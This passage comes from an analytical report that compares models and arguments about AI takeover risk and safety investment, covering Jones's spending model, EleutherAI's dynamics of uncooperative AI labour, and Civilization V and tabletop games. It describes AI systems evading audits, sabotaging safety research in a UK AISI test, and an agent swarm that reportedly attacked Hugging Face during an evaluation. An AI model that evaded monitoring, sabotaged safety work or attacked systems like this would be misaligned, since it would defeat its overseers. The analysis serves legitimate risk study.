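
### Whether developers would notice

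A growing uncooperative pool hides more of its behaviour, but in the model it usually can't hide the whole increase, because it takes time to get better at evasion. Observed misbehaviour therefore partly predicts the outcome. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, 60 percent of the sampled paths end below the line, compared with 29 percent if it is higher. The same comparison made when there is five times as much AI labour gives 79 and 22 percent.

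A good record still doesn't prove that development is safe. For every path that ends well, EleutherAI finds another that ends badly, and the observed misbehaviour on the two never differs by more than two percentage points. Developers can be more confident in a bad record, because if they observe misbehaviour in 20 percent of tasks, the true share must be above 10 percent.

EleutherAI considers one of its predictions supported so far, that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same AI if evasion is fixed and monitoring improves. In Anthropic's reports, scores for misaligned behaviour tend to rise when the company retests an old AI with a newer audit. This supports the idea that earlier audits missed something, but it's weak evidence for the rest of the model. The AI that judges the results changed between reports, so some of the rise could come from stricter judging. The prediction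 also doesn't test the settings for leakage and self-reproduction, which matter most.

A stronger test would keep old models and the conditions in which developers used them, and audit them repeatedly. If new audits eventually stopped finding more misbehaviour, the total would give an estimate of how much the first audit had missed. EleutherAI also predicts that observed misbehaviour will start to rise faster as AI takes over more of its own development, unless developers put more effort into finding and correcting it.

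*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how AI behaves when it does safety work. It places four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company and tests whether they sabotage safety research. It also tests whether the models can tell an evaluation from real use.

### Weak points in the model

EleutherAI points out that its model treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating. Most misbehaviour today is not. For example, an AI that gives one user a deceptive answer doesn't make its successors deceptive by doing so. EleutherAI expects this to change, and its model assumes from the start that it has. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent, with no extra safety work.

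The model also holds leakage constant, which could make it too optimistic. A more capable AI may pursue broader goals, which conflict more often with the rules its developers set. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, one generation of AI is suddenly much more misaligned than the last. EleutherAI represents this as a leakage of 0.9. Monitoring and correction would then each have to be 30 times as effective to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10 percent. But after such a sudden change, observed misbehaviour would also rise noticeably before the new AI had time to get better at evasion.

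The model also assumes that corrections never hit cooperative labour by mistake, so it understates the drawbacks of heavy monitoring. It treats all uncooperative AIs as reproducing equally well, although in practice the kinds that spread best would gradually make up more of the pool. EleutherAI also tests self-reproduction and leakage that fluctuate over time. Moderate fluctuations lower the fraction of sampled paths that stay below the line from 35 percent to between 25 and 29 percent, and large ones lower it to between 20 and 27 percent. A temporary rise in uncooperative labour can do lasting damage, while a temporary fall brings little lasting benefit.

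### From a share of labour to a takeover probability

The 35 percent of paths that stay below the 10 percent line is not a probability of avoiding takeover. EleutherAI chose the ranges for its random draws partly by judgment, and humans could lose control on a path below the line or keep it on a path above. To get a takeover probability, a modeller would have to add a rule that turns the uncooperative share into a hazard, and then convert growth in AI labour into months.

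How much safety work appears to help could depend on the rule that links the uncooperative share of AI labour to takeover risk. Suppose the monthly hazard is a tenth of that share, an invented figure. A share of 25 percent then gives a monthly hazard of 0.025 and a takeover probability of 45 percent over two years. Lowering the share to 10 percent reduces the probability to 21 percent. If uncooperative AI could take over only after it made up more than half of all AI labour, both shares would carry no risk, and the extra safety work would only widen the margin below that threshold.

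The hazard might depend on the amount of uncooperative labour rather than its share of all AI labour. In the first 28 months of the central path, the share doubles from 5 to 10 percent, but total AI labour grows 50-fold, so uncooperative labour grows about 100-fold. Safety work that held the share at 5 percent would halve the final amount of uncooperative labour, which would still be 50 times the starting amount.

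## How much spending on safety the economic models support

EleutherAI suggested that developers roughly triple their investment in safety, but its equations contain no prices, so they cannot show whether the extra safety would be worth the money. Economists put a value on a reduction in people's risk of death and compare it with the cost. Charles Jones (2025) does this for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He models human extinction caused by a misaligned AI or by a person who uses AI to design a virus, so his model includes some disasters that are not takeovers and leaves out a takeover that kills nobody.

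### The value of a small reduction in risk

Economists usually judge safety spending using the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they pay $10 million in total and can expect one fewer death among them. US government agencies use a value of about $10 million when deciding on safety rules.

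Suppose a ten-year research programme would cut the risk that AI kills everyone from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worth 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000 to each person, or $1,000 a year. US GDP is about $86,000 a person, so the programme would be worth up to 1.2 percent of GDP a year. For 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion a year.

This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes even without counting future generations.

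### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his thought experiment, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should accept a risk of up to 33 percent. If each doubling adds only a half or a quarter as much as the one before, Jones puts the limit at 2 percent or less.

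Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth six times a year's consumption, a figure from economist Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* If each doubling of income adds half as much value as the last, all future doublings raise the value of a year only from six to seven. People would then refuse an existential risk above one in seven, even for unlimited wealth. Extra years of life don't lose value in this way. If AI also halved death rates, society should accept a risk of about 25 percent, even if each doubling of income added only a quarter as much value as the last.

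### Jones's spending model

The 2025 model takes the arrival of advanced AI as given. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period of T years. If people spend a share x of GDP on reducing the risk in each of those years, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. The parameter α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets it by choosing ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate:

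α = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

In the central case, the starting risk is 1 percent, spending can remove half of it, ξ is one half and the period is ten years. Spending one year's worth of GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's worth lowers it to 0.625 percent, but no amount of spending brings it below 0.5 percent. Jones assumes these values and varies them to see how much they matter.

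A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. Jones reduces this to about 122, because people will have fewer years left when the risk arrives and because he discounts the future by 1 percent a year. People should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much as it gains, which happens when

e^(αx) = αφδ₀ × 122 × (1 − x)².

The factor (1 − x)² accounts for people valuing each remaining dollar more as they give up consumption. In the central case, α is 6.93 and both sides of the equation equal 3.0 when x is 0.158, so the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

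| Change from the central case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
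| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people also count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount to spend, because removing most of the removable risk takes less money. The last row adds as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the usual amount, which triples what extinction would cost.

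Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the starting risk from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 99 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. If the starting risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent.

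### When the best amount is zero

In a third of the main simulations, the best spending is zero. This happens when even the first dollar costs more than it gains, which in the equation means that αφδ₀ × 122 is below 1. In the central case it is 4.2. With the other inputs at their central values, the best spending falls to zero if

- the starting risk is below 0.24 percent,
- spending can remove less than 12 percent of the risk,
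- a year's GDP eliminates less than 15 percent of the removable risk, or
- a life is worth less than $2.4 million.

Smaller changes combined have the same effect. For example, halving the starting risk, the removable share and the value of life divides 4.2 by eight, which gives 0.53.

### Counting the cost of all ten years

Jones's percentages appear to be too high because his equation measures costs and benefits in different units. Spending is in units of ten years of GDP, while the value of a life is in units of one year of consumption, with a life worth 180 of them. In the central case, spending a full year's GDP costs $86,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The first dollars spent return slightly more than the average, but still only about 40 cents each.

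Counting the cost of all ten years makes the right-hand side of the equation ten times smaller. Optimal spending is then zero in the central case and in every other row of the table except the last, where it is 2.7 percent of GDP. Most of the main simulations would also give zero, since their starting risk never exceeds 2 percent.

Multiplying the starting risk by ten exactly offsets this correction, so Jones's figures for starting risks of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent apply instead to 5, 10 and 20 percent.

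| Starting risk | Best spending, with all ten years' cost counted | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 2.6% | 1% of GDP a year | 2.5% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 12.0% |

Large spending therefore still makes sense at the 5 percent median from the survey of AI researchers, but at Jones's more cautious 1 percent it makes sense only if safety work is more effective than he assumes.

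Safety spending could easily be more effective than Jones assumes. In his central case, removing a quarter of the risk requires spending a year's US GDP, or about $31 trillion. In his formula, the hundredth billion dollars is also almost as useful as the first, although funders would presumably choose the best projects first. If the first projects are much better than the average, some spending is worthwhile even where the table shows none.

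A simpler test uses the value of a statistical life and needs no formula for how effective the spending is. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $1 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. For $100 billion, which Jones considers straightforward to justify, the reduction has to be at least one in 34,000, or 0.003 percentage points. These reductions are small, but the productivity of safety research is unknown, so nobody can say whether a given budget would achieve them.

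### What societies have paid to reduce other risks

Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Using an earlier model, Jones and two co-authors estimated that Americans would have given up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. But the pandemic was short, and Jones acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the best amount.

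Judith Chevalier (2025) also points out, in *Existential AI risk*, that money spent on preventing extinction protects everyone, including people in countries that pay nothing. During the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first.

She therefore looks at asteroid defence, which has the same problem. By her rough estimates, the United States has spent up to $3 billion since 2015 and lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. This saves about 4,100 lives on average, at a cost of around $0.75 million each. The corresponding figure in Jones's calculation is $7.5 million. Valuing a life at $0.75 million instead would reduce the best level of spending in his central case to zero, even without the correction for ten years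 of cost.

People may care about preventing extinction even though spending on asteroid defence is low. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough against a very unlikely disaster, and expects this to be even harder for AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion. Climate change is a more encouraging precedent. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on mitigating and preventing it.

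### Current spending on AI safety

Donors spend far less than this on AI safety, though the amount is rising quickly. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

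Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, lists 13 funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million for 2025. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Besides research, the total covers activities such as training programmes, policy work and some protection against biological threats.

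One percent of US GDP is about $310 billion, nearly 170 times the expected total for safety spending in 2026. That total leaves out most government funding, but the government amounts on record are small. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports £27 million in total for its alignment research programme, some of it from companies and donors.

A larger omission is safety research inside AI companies. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP. Gan assumes that 5 percent of computing power goes to safety. If companies devoted the same share of their AI investment to safety, they would spend about $16 billion a year. That would be more than eight times the grants, but only a twentieth of $310 billion.

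Donors could not raise their spending to that level quickly. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient Giving staff, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give or invest tens of billions of dollars over several years but depend on a very small number of people to find and check projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving might distribute $100 million in the first year. At that rate, distributing $310 billion a year would take 3,100 grantmakers, but the funders on Manifund's list have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff. Jones's model leaves out this limit and assumes that a dollar spent in the first year buys as much safety as a dollar spent in the tenth.

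### One decision-maker and one kind of spending

Jones's model has a single decision-maker who pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit, whereas a real country receives only part of the benefit. A country of 10 million people with the same value of life would need a risk reduction of one in 100,000 to justify spending $1 billion, 34 times what the United States would need. It would do better to let a larger country pay. Chevalier also warns that if rich countries limit their own AI development, others may take more risks to gain the economic benefits.

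The model also leaves out competition between developers. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones acknowledges the pressure on companies to race and suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. If racing developers offset some of the safety gains, each dollar would achieve less.

Lashkari questions whether spending on safety is a separate choice, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how AI develops. A rule that slowed development would reduce some of the growth in *The AI Dilemma*, and the 2025 model doesn't include that loss. Jones's decision-maker also chooses a budget only once, before learning anything about the danger. In Lashkari's alternative, society chooses how much AI to use and how much to spend on safety in each period, and its earlier choices affect what it learns. A modest budget could then be worthwhile partly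 because it would provide evidence about how much risk additional spending would remove.

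## Games that put safety research and takeover risk into their rules

In the models described so far, equations determine what developers and governments do, whereas in a game the players decide. The rules determine only the consequences of those decisions, so one can treat the rules as a model of takeover and ask what raises the risk, what lowers it, whether chance plays a part and who loses.

### A shared risk counter in Civilization V

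*Civilization V* is a strategy game in which each player leads a civilisation from ancient times into the future. In January 2018, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge released a modification called *Superintelligence*. The developer Shai Shapira built it, and the CSER researcher Shahar Avin managed the project. Players of the original game can win through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, but in the modified game they must instead build a superintelligence, using points produced by AI research labs.

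Every research lab on the map, whoever owns it, also adds to a shared counter of AI risk. According to *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, a Rock Paper Shotgun review by someone who played the mod, a superintelligence escapes control and everybody loses if the counter reaches 800. Chance plays no part, so takeover is impossible at 799 and certain at 800.

Safety labs slow the counter, but the technology for them becomes available long after the technology for AI research. Players can build safety labs in their own cities or pay city-states, which are small independent neighbours, to build them. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, players can also negotiate AI treaties with other civilisations. Military AI gives its owner an advantage in war but adds significantly to the counter, which raises the risk for every player.

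CSER wanted players to experience the difficult decisions on the way to superintelligence, including what happens if they invest too little in safety research. Avin said in MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* that the team also wanted to test its own understanding of the risk by building it into a simulated world, and to see how players would respond. In The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*, he calls investment in AI safety "in some sense altruistic" and says the game tries to replicate this. A safety lab uses resources that its owner could have spent on research or an army, but it protects every civilisation from takeover.

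### How many safety labs are enough

As an example with invented rates, suppose the world has ten AI research labs, each adding one point a turn to the counter. One player owns four of them and needs 120 turns to win. Rivals own the other six. Without safety labs, the counter reaches 800 at turn 80 and everyone loses.

Now suppose safety labs become available at turn 40, when the counter is at 400, and each lab removes half a point a turn. With ten safety labs, the counter would rise by five points a turn and reach 800 just as the player finished. With eleven, it would rise by 4.5 points a turn, and the player would win with the counter at 760.

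The table shows how many safety labs the player needs if they start work at other times.

| Turn when safety labs start work | Counter at that turn | Safety labs needed | Total turns of safety work | Counter when the player wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 840 | 780 |
| 40 | 400 | 11 | 880 | 760 |
| 60 | 600 | 14 | 840 | 780 |
| 70 | 700 | 17 | 850 | 775 |

Starting late requires more labs, but the total amount of safety work hardly changes, because each lab removes half a point a turn no matter when it operates. Players of a game with this additive rule would learn that they can catch up on safety later if they run enough labs at once. In Gan's model, by contrast, early research is worth more than late research.

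The example also shows why safety spending is only partly altruistic. If the player builds all eleven safety labs, it offsets a counter that rises mostly because of its rivals. But it also has a selfish reason to build them, since it would otherwise lose a game it is about to win. A rival with no chance of winning lacks this reason because it loses either way. Such a rival is in the same position as a team in Armstrong and colleagues' race that considers another team's success as bad as a takeover.

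One player could not prevent takeover just by closing its own research labs. If it closed all four at the start and nobody built safety labs, its rivals' six labs would still bring the counter to 800 by turn 134, unless a rival won first.

Under these rates, the player could also avoid takeover by racing. Winning takes 480 lab-turns of research, which four labs complete in 120 turns and ten labs complete in 48. The player's own labs add 480 points to the counter in both cases, but the rivals' six labs add only 288 points in 48 turns, compared with 720 in 120 turns. With ten labs, the player wins with the counter at 768, without building any safety labs. The player's own points work like step hazard, while the rivals' points work like state hazard because they build up with time. Racing helps here only because a win ends the danger from everyone's AI, and it would stop helping if the rivals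 responded by building more labs.

### A certain takeover at a known point

The best-known criticism of the modification comes from Mike Cook, who created Angelina, a program that designs games. His blog post *Scientific Victory* is quoted in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a MetaFilter forum discussion. He objects that takeover "will always happen unless players avert it". In his view, this presents AI to players as fundamentally unsafe and any experiment with it as bound to end in disaster. He adds that the name of a famous university makes players more likely to take the message seriously. He also suspects that the modification was more a branding exercise for CSER than an effort to inform the public.

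Cook is right that the designers assumed the danger instead of deriving it. The rules make takeover certain if research continues for long enough without safety labs, although a player can avoid it without any safety work by winning first, as the racing example shows. Avin acknowledged to MIT Technology Review that the game might add to fears about AI, but argued that players also see the tools they have for reducing the risk. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer thought the modification explained the danger too little rather than exaggerating it, since the arguments for taking it seriously were mostly in an in-game encyclopedia that he noticed only after he finished playing.

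His main objection was that players know exactly when takeover will happen, while much of the real danger comes from not knowing. That knowledge affects how much safety work is worth doing. In the example where safety labs start at turn 40, the first ten labs only postpone takeover, the eleventh prevents it, and a twelfth would achieve nothing.

Suppose instead that the limit is hidden and equally likely to be anywhere between 400 and 1,200. With no safety labs, the counter would reach 1,200 by the time the player finished, so takeover would be certain. Each safety lab removes 40 points over the remaining 80 turns, so each of the first twenty lowers the probability of takeover by 5 percentage points. Eleven labs now leave a 45 percent risk, and twenty eliminate it.

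A hidden limit would not satisfy Cook, because takeover would still be certain if nobody did any safety work. A designer who wanted to allow for AI being harmless could include a limit in only one game in ten. But then a player who ignored safety in ten games would have a 35 percent chance of never seeing a takeover. One MetaFilter commenter similarly argued that nobody is going to play a game 10,000 times to see a rare event. If a designer has only one game to make players think about an unlikely disaster, that is a strong reason to make the disaster likely in the game.

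The need to entertain creates a similar problem. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer conceded that a long game that ended without warning would probably not be much fun. Avin (2024) argues in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that there is no obvious reason to expect a good fictional story to be a useful guide to the future, and he finds similar limitations in video games.

Players' experiences also depended heavily on their position. At the difficulty level the reviewer chose, he was so far ahead of his neighbours that military AI did not tempt him, and he could wait for safety labs before building many research labs. Avin found that a player caught between two aggressive civilisations struggles to manage AI risk because the wars use up the player's resources. A closed group of testers gave mixed responses before the release.

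### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which people play decision-makers and a facilitator works out what happens next. It began in 2017 as an unstructured role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early events, with between 3 and 70 participants, and a more structured version for eight players, in which two players represent each of the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent.

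Each organisation has a limited amount of AI talent to assign to research or products. A technology tree shows which advances have to come before others. The player rolls one die for each unit of talent assigned to a project, and the dice determine whether the project succeeds. A number called "world chaos" measures global instability, including harm from AI.

A later version, which the designers ran online and then also in person, simplifies the technology tree to two paths. Each turn, a team describes up to two policy actions in its own words and allocates its AI research. It can keep either secret from the other teams. The facilitator resolves all the teams' actions together, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power. Each team has its own victory conditions, and some outcomes make everyone lose.

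In this version, the facilitator decides how safe an advanced AI is, since no formula links safety research to the probability of takeover. Players who invest in safety have to convince the facilitator that the investment would work. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that facilitators did not all judge safety in the same way.

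Players may not know how safe their AI is, either. In one of the early unstructured games, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and a facilitator decided how fast the technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved. The game ended in 2035 with reports that someone had built AGI. The sources of those reports were between 25 and 75 percent confident that it was safe.

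### What players did

In almost all of the early games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. The number of options could also overwhelm them, and some then chose research projects at random or settled for the first that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues think this may partly reflect the game's design, but that real decision-makers could face the same problem if AI speeds up AI research.

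Cooperation on safety helped all players, and they often could not reach a good outcome without it. Players reached agreements more easily if they started cooperating early, were inclined to help others, or saw a common threat, such as an unsafe AI nearing completion. Such a threat sometimes led players to overlook earlier espionage or sabotage.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. In these games, technology companies usually raced each other. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Companies rarely cooperated unless a government stepped in, for example by nationalising them or forming a public-private partnership. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety.

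The games differed from the racing models in several ways. The models usually have a single winner, but in the games several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. Players also stole each other's AI models and research secrets, which can erase a lead that would be secure in a racing model. The losing side sometimes used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI, whereas a team that falls behind in Armstrong and colleagues' race can only cut its own precautions.

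A military attack might reduce the danger from misaligned AI while creating another danger, so a model that includes only takeover risk would leave out part of the harm from a race. Running the games made the three facilitators much more worried about war between countries. They also came to believe that governments with opposing ideologies often need to guarantee each other's autonomy before they can reach a good outcome. They do not expect companies and countries to contribute equally to safety research, but they consider coordination on it critical.

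The AI Futures Project has its own tabletop exercise. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write *AI 2027*. Such exercises can reveal moves that a lone writer would miss. But if the same people write the scenario and design the exercise, the exercise does not independently support the scenario, because any mistaken belief about how AI would behave could influence both.

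### What game results can show

Games provide some evidence about how people behave when others are making decisions at the same time. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which experts and novices tried to predict people's decisions in real conflicts. Both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who acted out the roles and interacted with one another predicted the decisions much more accurately.

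That experiment supports using games to study how companies might respond to a rival's progress or whether governments might keep an agreement. It does not show that role-play can predict what a misaligned AI would do or to what extent safety research would prevent it. Its researchers could compare the predictions with decisions people had made, which is impossible for AI takeover. A human playing an AI can also only guess how it would behave.

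Playing more games would not solve this problem, because it would only measure the facilitators' own judgment more precisely. Suppose facilitators always decide that an AI built with a large safety effort has a 40 percent chance of taking over, an invented figure. The share of such games ending in takeover would probably be within about 15 percentage points of 40 percent after 43 games, and within about 1.5 points after 4,300. The games would give the same result if the true chance were 5 or 80 percent.

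The competition in the games is also partly a response to conditions the designers chose. Avin and colleagues made AI talent scarce so that players would compete and look for creative solutions. They also compressed large advances in AI into a short period, partly to make the game more engaging. But the rules did not force players to race, so it is still informative that they did, even after earlier advances had proved risky.

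The choice of players also matters. Five of the 43 later games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where many people are worried about AI risk or work on it. In at least 25 of the 43, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most in-person games took place in Britain or the United States and none in China, although the exercise is largely about competition between the United States and China.

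The players were acting out roles, so racing by players who worry about AI does not necessarily mean that real executives would race even more. A safety researcher who believes that chief executives are reckless may play a reckless one, and the result then reflects the researcher's opinion of executives. Players can also find unfamiliar roles hard to play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Few players in the early games knew what the head of an AI company cares about or can do.

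The evidence for the recurring patterns is also limited. The three facilitators who reported them had helped design the game and write the study. They had completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis relied on memory. Each listed observations separately before the group compared them, which reduced the pressure to agree. But they had exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

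Designers could learn more by changing only one rule. For example, they could randomly assign groups to a version of the Civilization game with a known limit or one with a hidden limit, then compare how many groups build enough safety labs to avoid takeover. If the true rates were 30 percent in one version and 50 percent in the other, they would need about 90 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. At the average length of an *Intelligence Rising* session, this would require more than 800 hours of play, over four times as much as in the 43 games.

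## How the models compare with informal arguments for safety investment

People mostly argue about AI safety in essays and speeches, but their arguments still depend on quantities in the models, such as the productivity of safety research or the length of a developer's lead. Putting numbers on five of these arguments shows which conclusions follow as stated and which need an unstated assumption. Most of the numbers below come from Gan's takeoff equations, starting from a 75 percent risk at full speed, so they are no more reliable than the judgments behind that figure.

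### Safety research is neglected

Safety research gets few people and little money compared with capability research, and the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements. More safety research should therefore greatly reduce the risk of takeover. Gan cites a 2024 warning by Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers that safety research is lagging. EleutherAI takes a similar view, advising developers to triple their safety investment.

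Gan's equations include the idea that early effort adds more learning than later effort, because part of what a developer learns grows with the square root of its safety share. An extra percentage point of computing power adds about five times as much learning at a safety share of 1 percent as at 25 percent. But how much early or later effort lowers the risk depends on safety productivity, which can be low in a neglected field. Developers in the model start with a 5 percent safety share whatever the productivity. Moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers the takeover probability by 29 percentage points at the fitted productivity, but by only 7 at a quarter of it.

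The starting risk also limits how much research can achieve. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, with no change in the pace of development, multiplies the cumulative hazard by about 0.44. That lowers a 75 percent risk to 46 percent and a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent. Someone who accepts the median answer from the survey of AI researchers should therefore expect a reduction of about three percentage points from an increase in safety research that has a much larger effect in Gan's main scenario.

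Some people who worry about takeover doubt that the outcome depends on growth in the safety field. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* argues that humanity has a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover even if the communities and research fields focused on misaligned AI hardly grow. This is compatible with a 75 percent risk of takeover, which leaves a one in four chance of avoiding it. It contradicts only the stronger claim that takeover will happen unless many more people work on preventing it.

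The argument also assumes that developers won't respond. In the race between three developers, they speed up, so the same increase in the safety share lowers the risk to 54 percent instead of 46. The offset can be larger in other models. The conclusion follows in Gan's main scenario, but the neglect of safety research alone doesn't establish it. In Jones's model, for instance, the best budget is zero when spending can remove too little of the risk, however little anyone has spent so far.

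### A year or two would let safety catch up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He had changed his mind about the pace of AI development because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

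He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because AI then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying its alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use a slowdown to work on alignment, interpretability, testing and "operational excellence". The slowdown would also have to be coordinated, so that no developer lost its commercial position and the United States kept its lead.

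A pause at the start of Gan's takeoff period represents this proposal favourably, although Amodei wants slower progress rather than a halt. The table shows the probability of takeover if the developer pauses for one or two years and then follows its original path. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research | One year, usual safety share | Two years, usual safety share | One year, research computing power moved to safety | Two years, research computing power moved to safety |
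|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 40% | 18% | 15% | 3% |
| Half the fitted value | 57% | 41% | 38% | 16% |
| A year at the usual share removes 10% of later hazard | 72% | 69% | 68% | 60% |

Amodei's conclusion follows in the first two rows but barely in the third. The 40 percent isn't evidence for his conclusion, because Gan chose the fitted productivity to produce it. The other figures show what else someone who accepts the 40 percent should expect, and how quickly the benefit shrinks for someone who doesn't.

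His comparison with 2023 could also favour waiting before slowing down, because if today's AI is a much better subject for research than the AI of three years ago, next year's may be better still. But the danger grows too, and the value of a month's delay depends on both the danger and how much researchers can learn from the AI available at the time. In Gan's tests, rising productivity in safety research favours a much later pause only if knowledge gained early also fades.

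In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and he has claimed that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, according to Gan.

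"Greatly reduce" and "very small" are different targets, and they can differ widely under Gan's equations. If "very small" means a 5 percent risk, the pause would have to last 3.9 years at the fitted productivity and the usual safety share. At half that productivity, no pause would be long enough, because even waiting forever with the first AI carries a 5.3 percent risk. If the developer moves its research computing power into safety, the pause would have to last 1.6 years at the fitted productivity and 3.6 years at half of it. Lifland's "many years" is therefore right if safety research is fairly unproductive or if developers give it only a small share of computing power. A developer that redirected most of its effort to safety might manage with Amodei's year or two, provided that research is as productive as Gan's fit implies.

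The measures under discussion would also delay AI development by much less than a year. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly stronger AI to improve its successors. Lifland projects that this would delay the end of the takeoff period by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day version would delay it by about four weeks if the company maintained it throughout takeoff. Postponing one run of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain projections.

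A four-month pause at the very start, with the usual safety share, would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent. But a waiting period, like Gan's lag on research models, adds most of its time late in the takeoff period. Gan's much longer lag raised the risk at half the fitted productivity. The months of delay that Lifland projects would help only if researchers learned enough while a dangerous AI was already in use.

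### The careful developer should get ahead and spend its lead on safety

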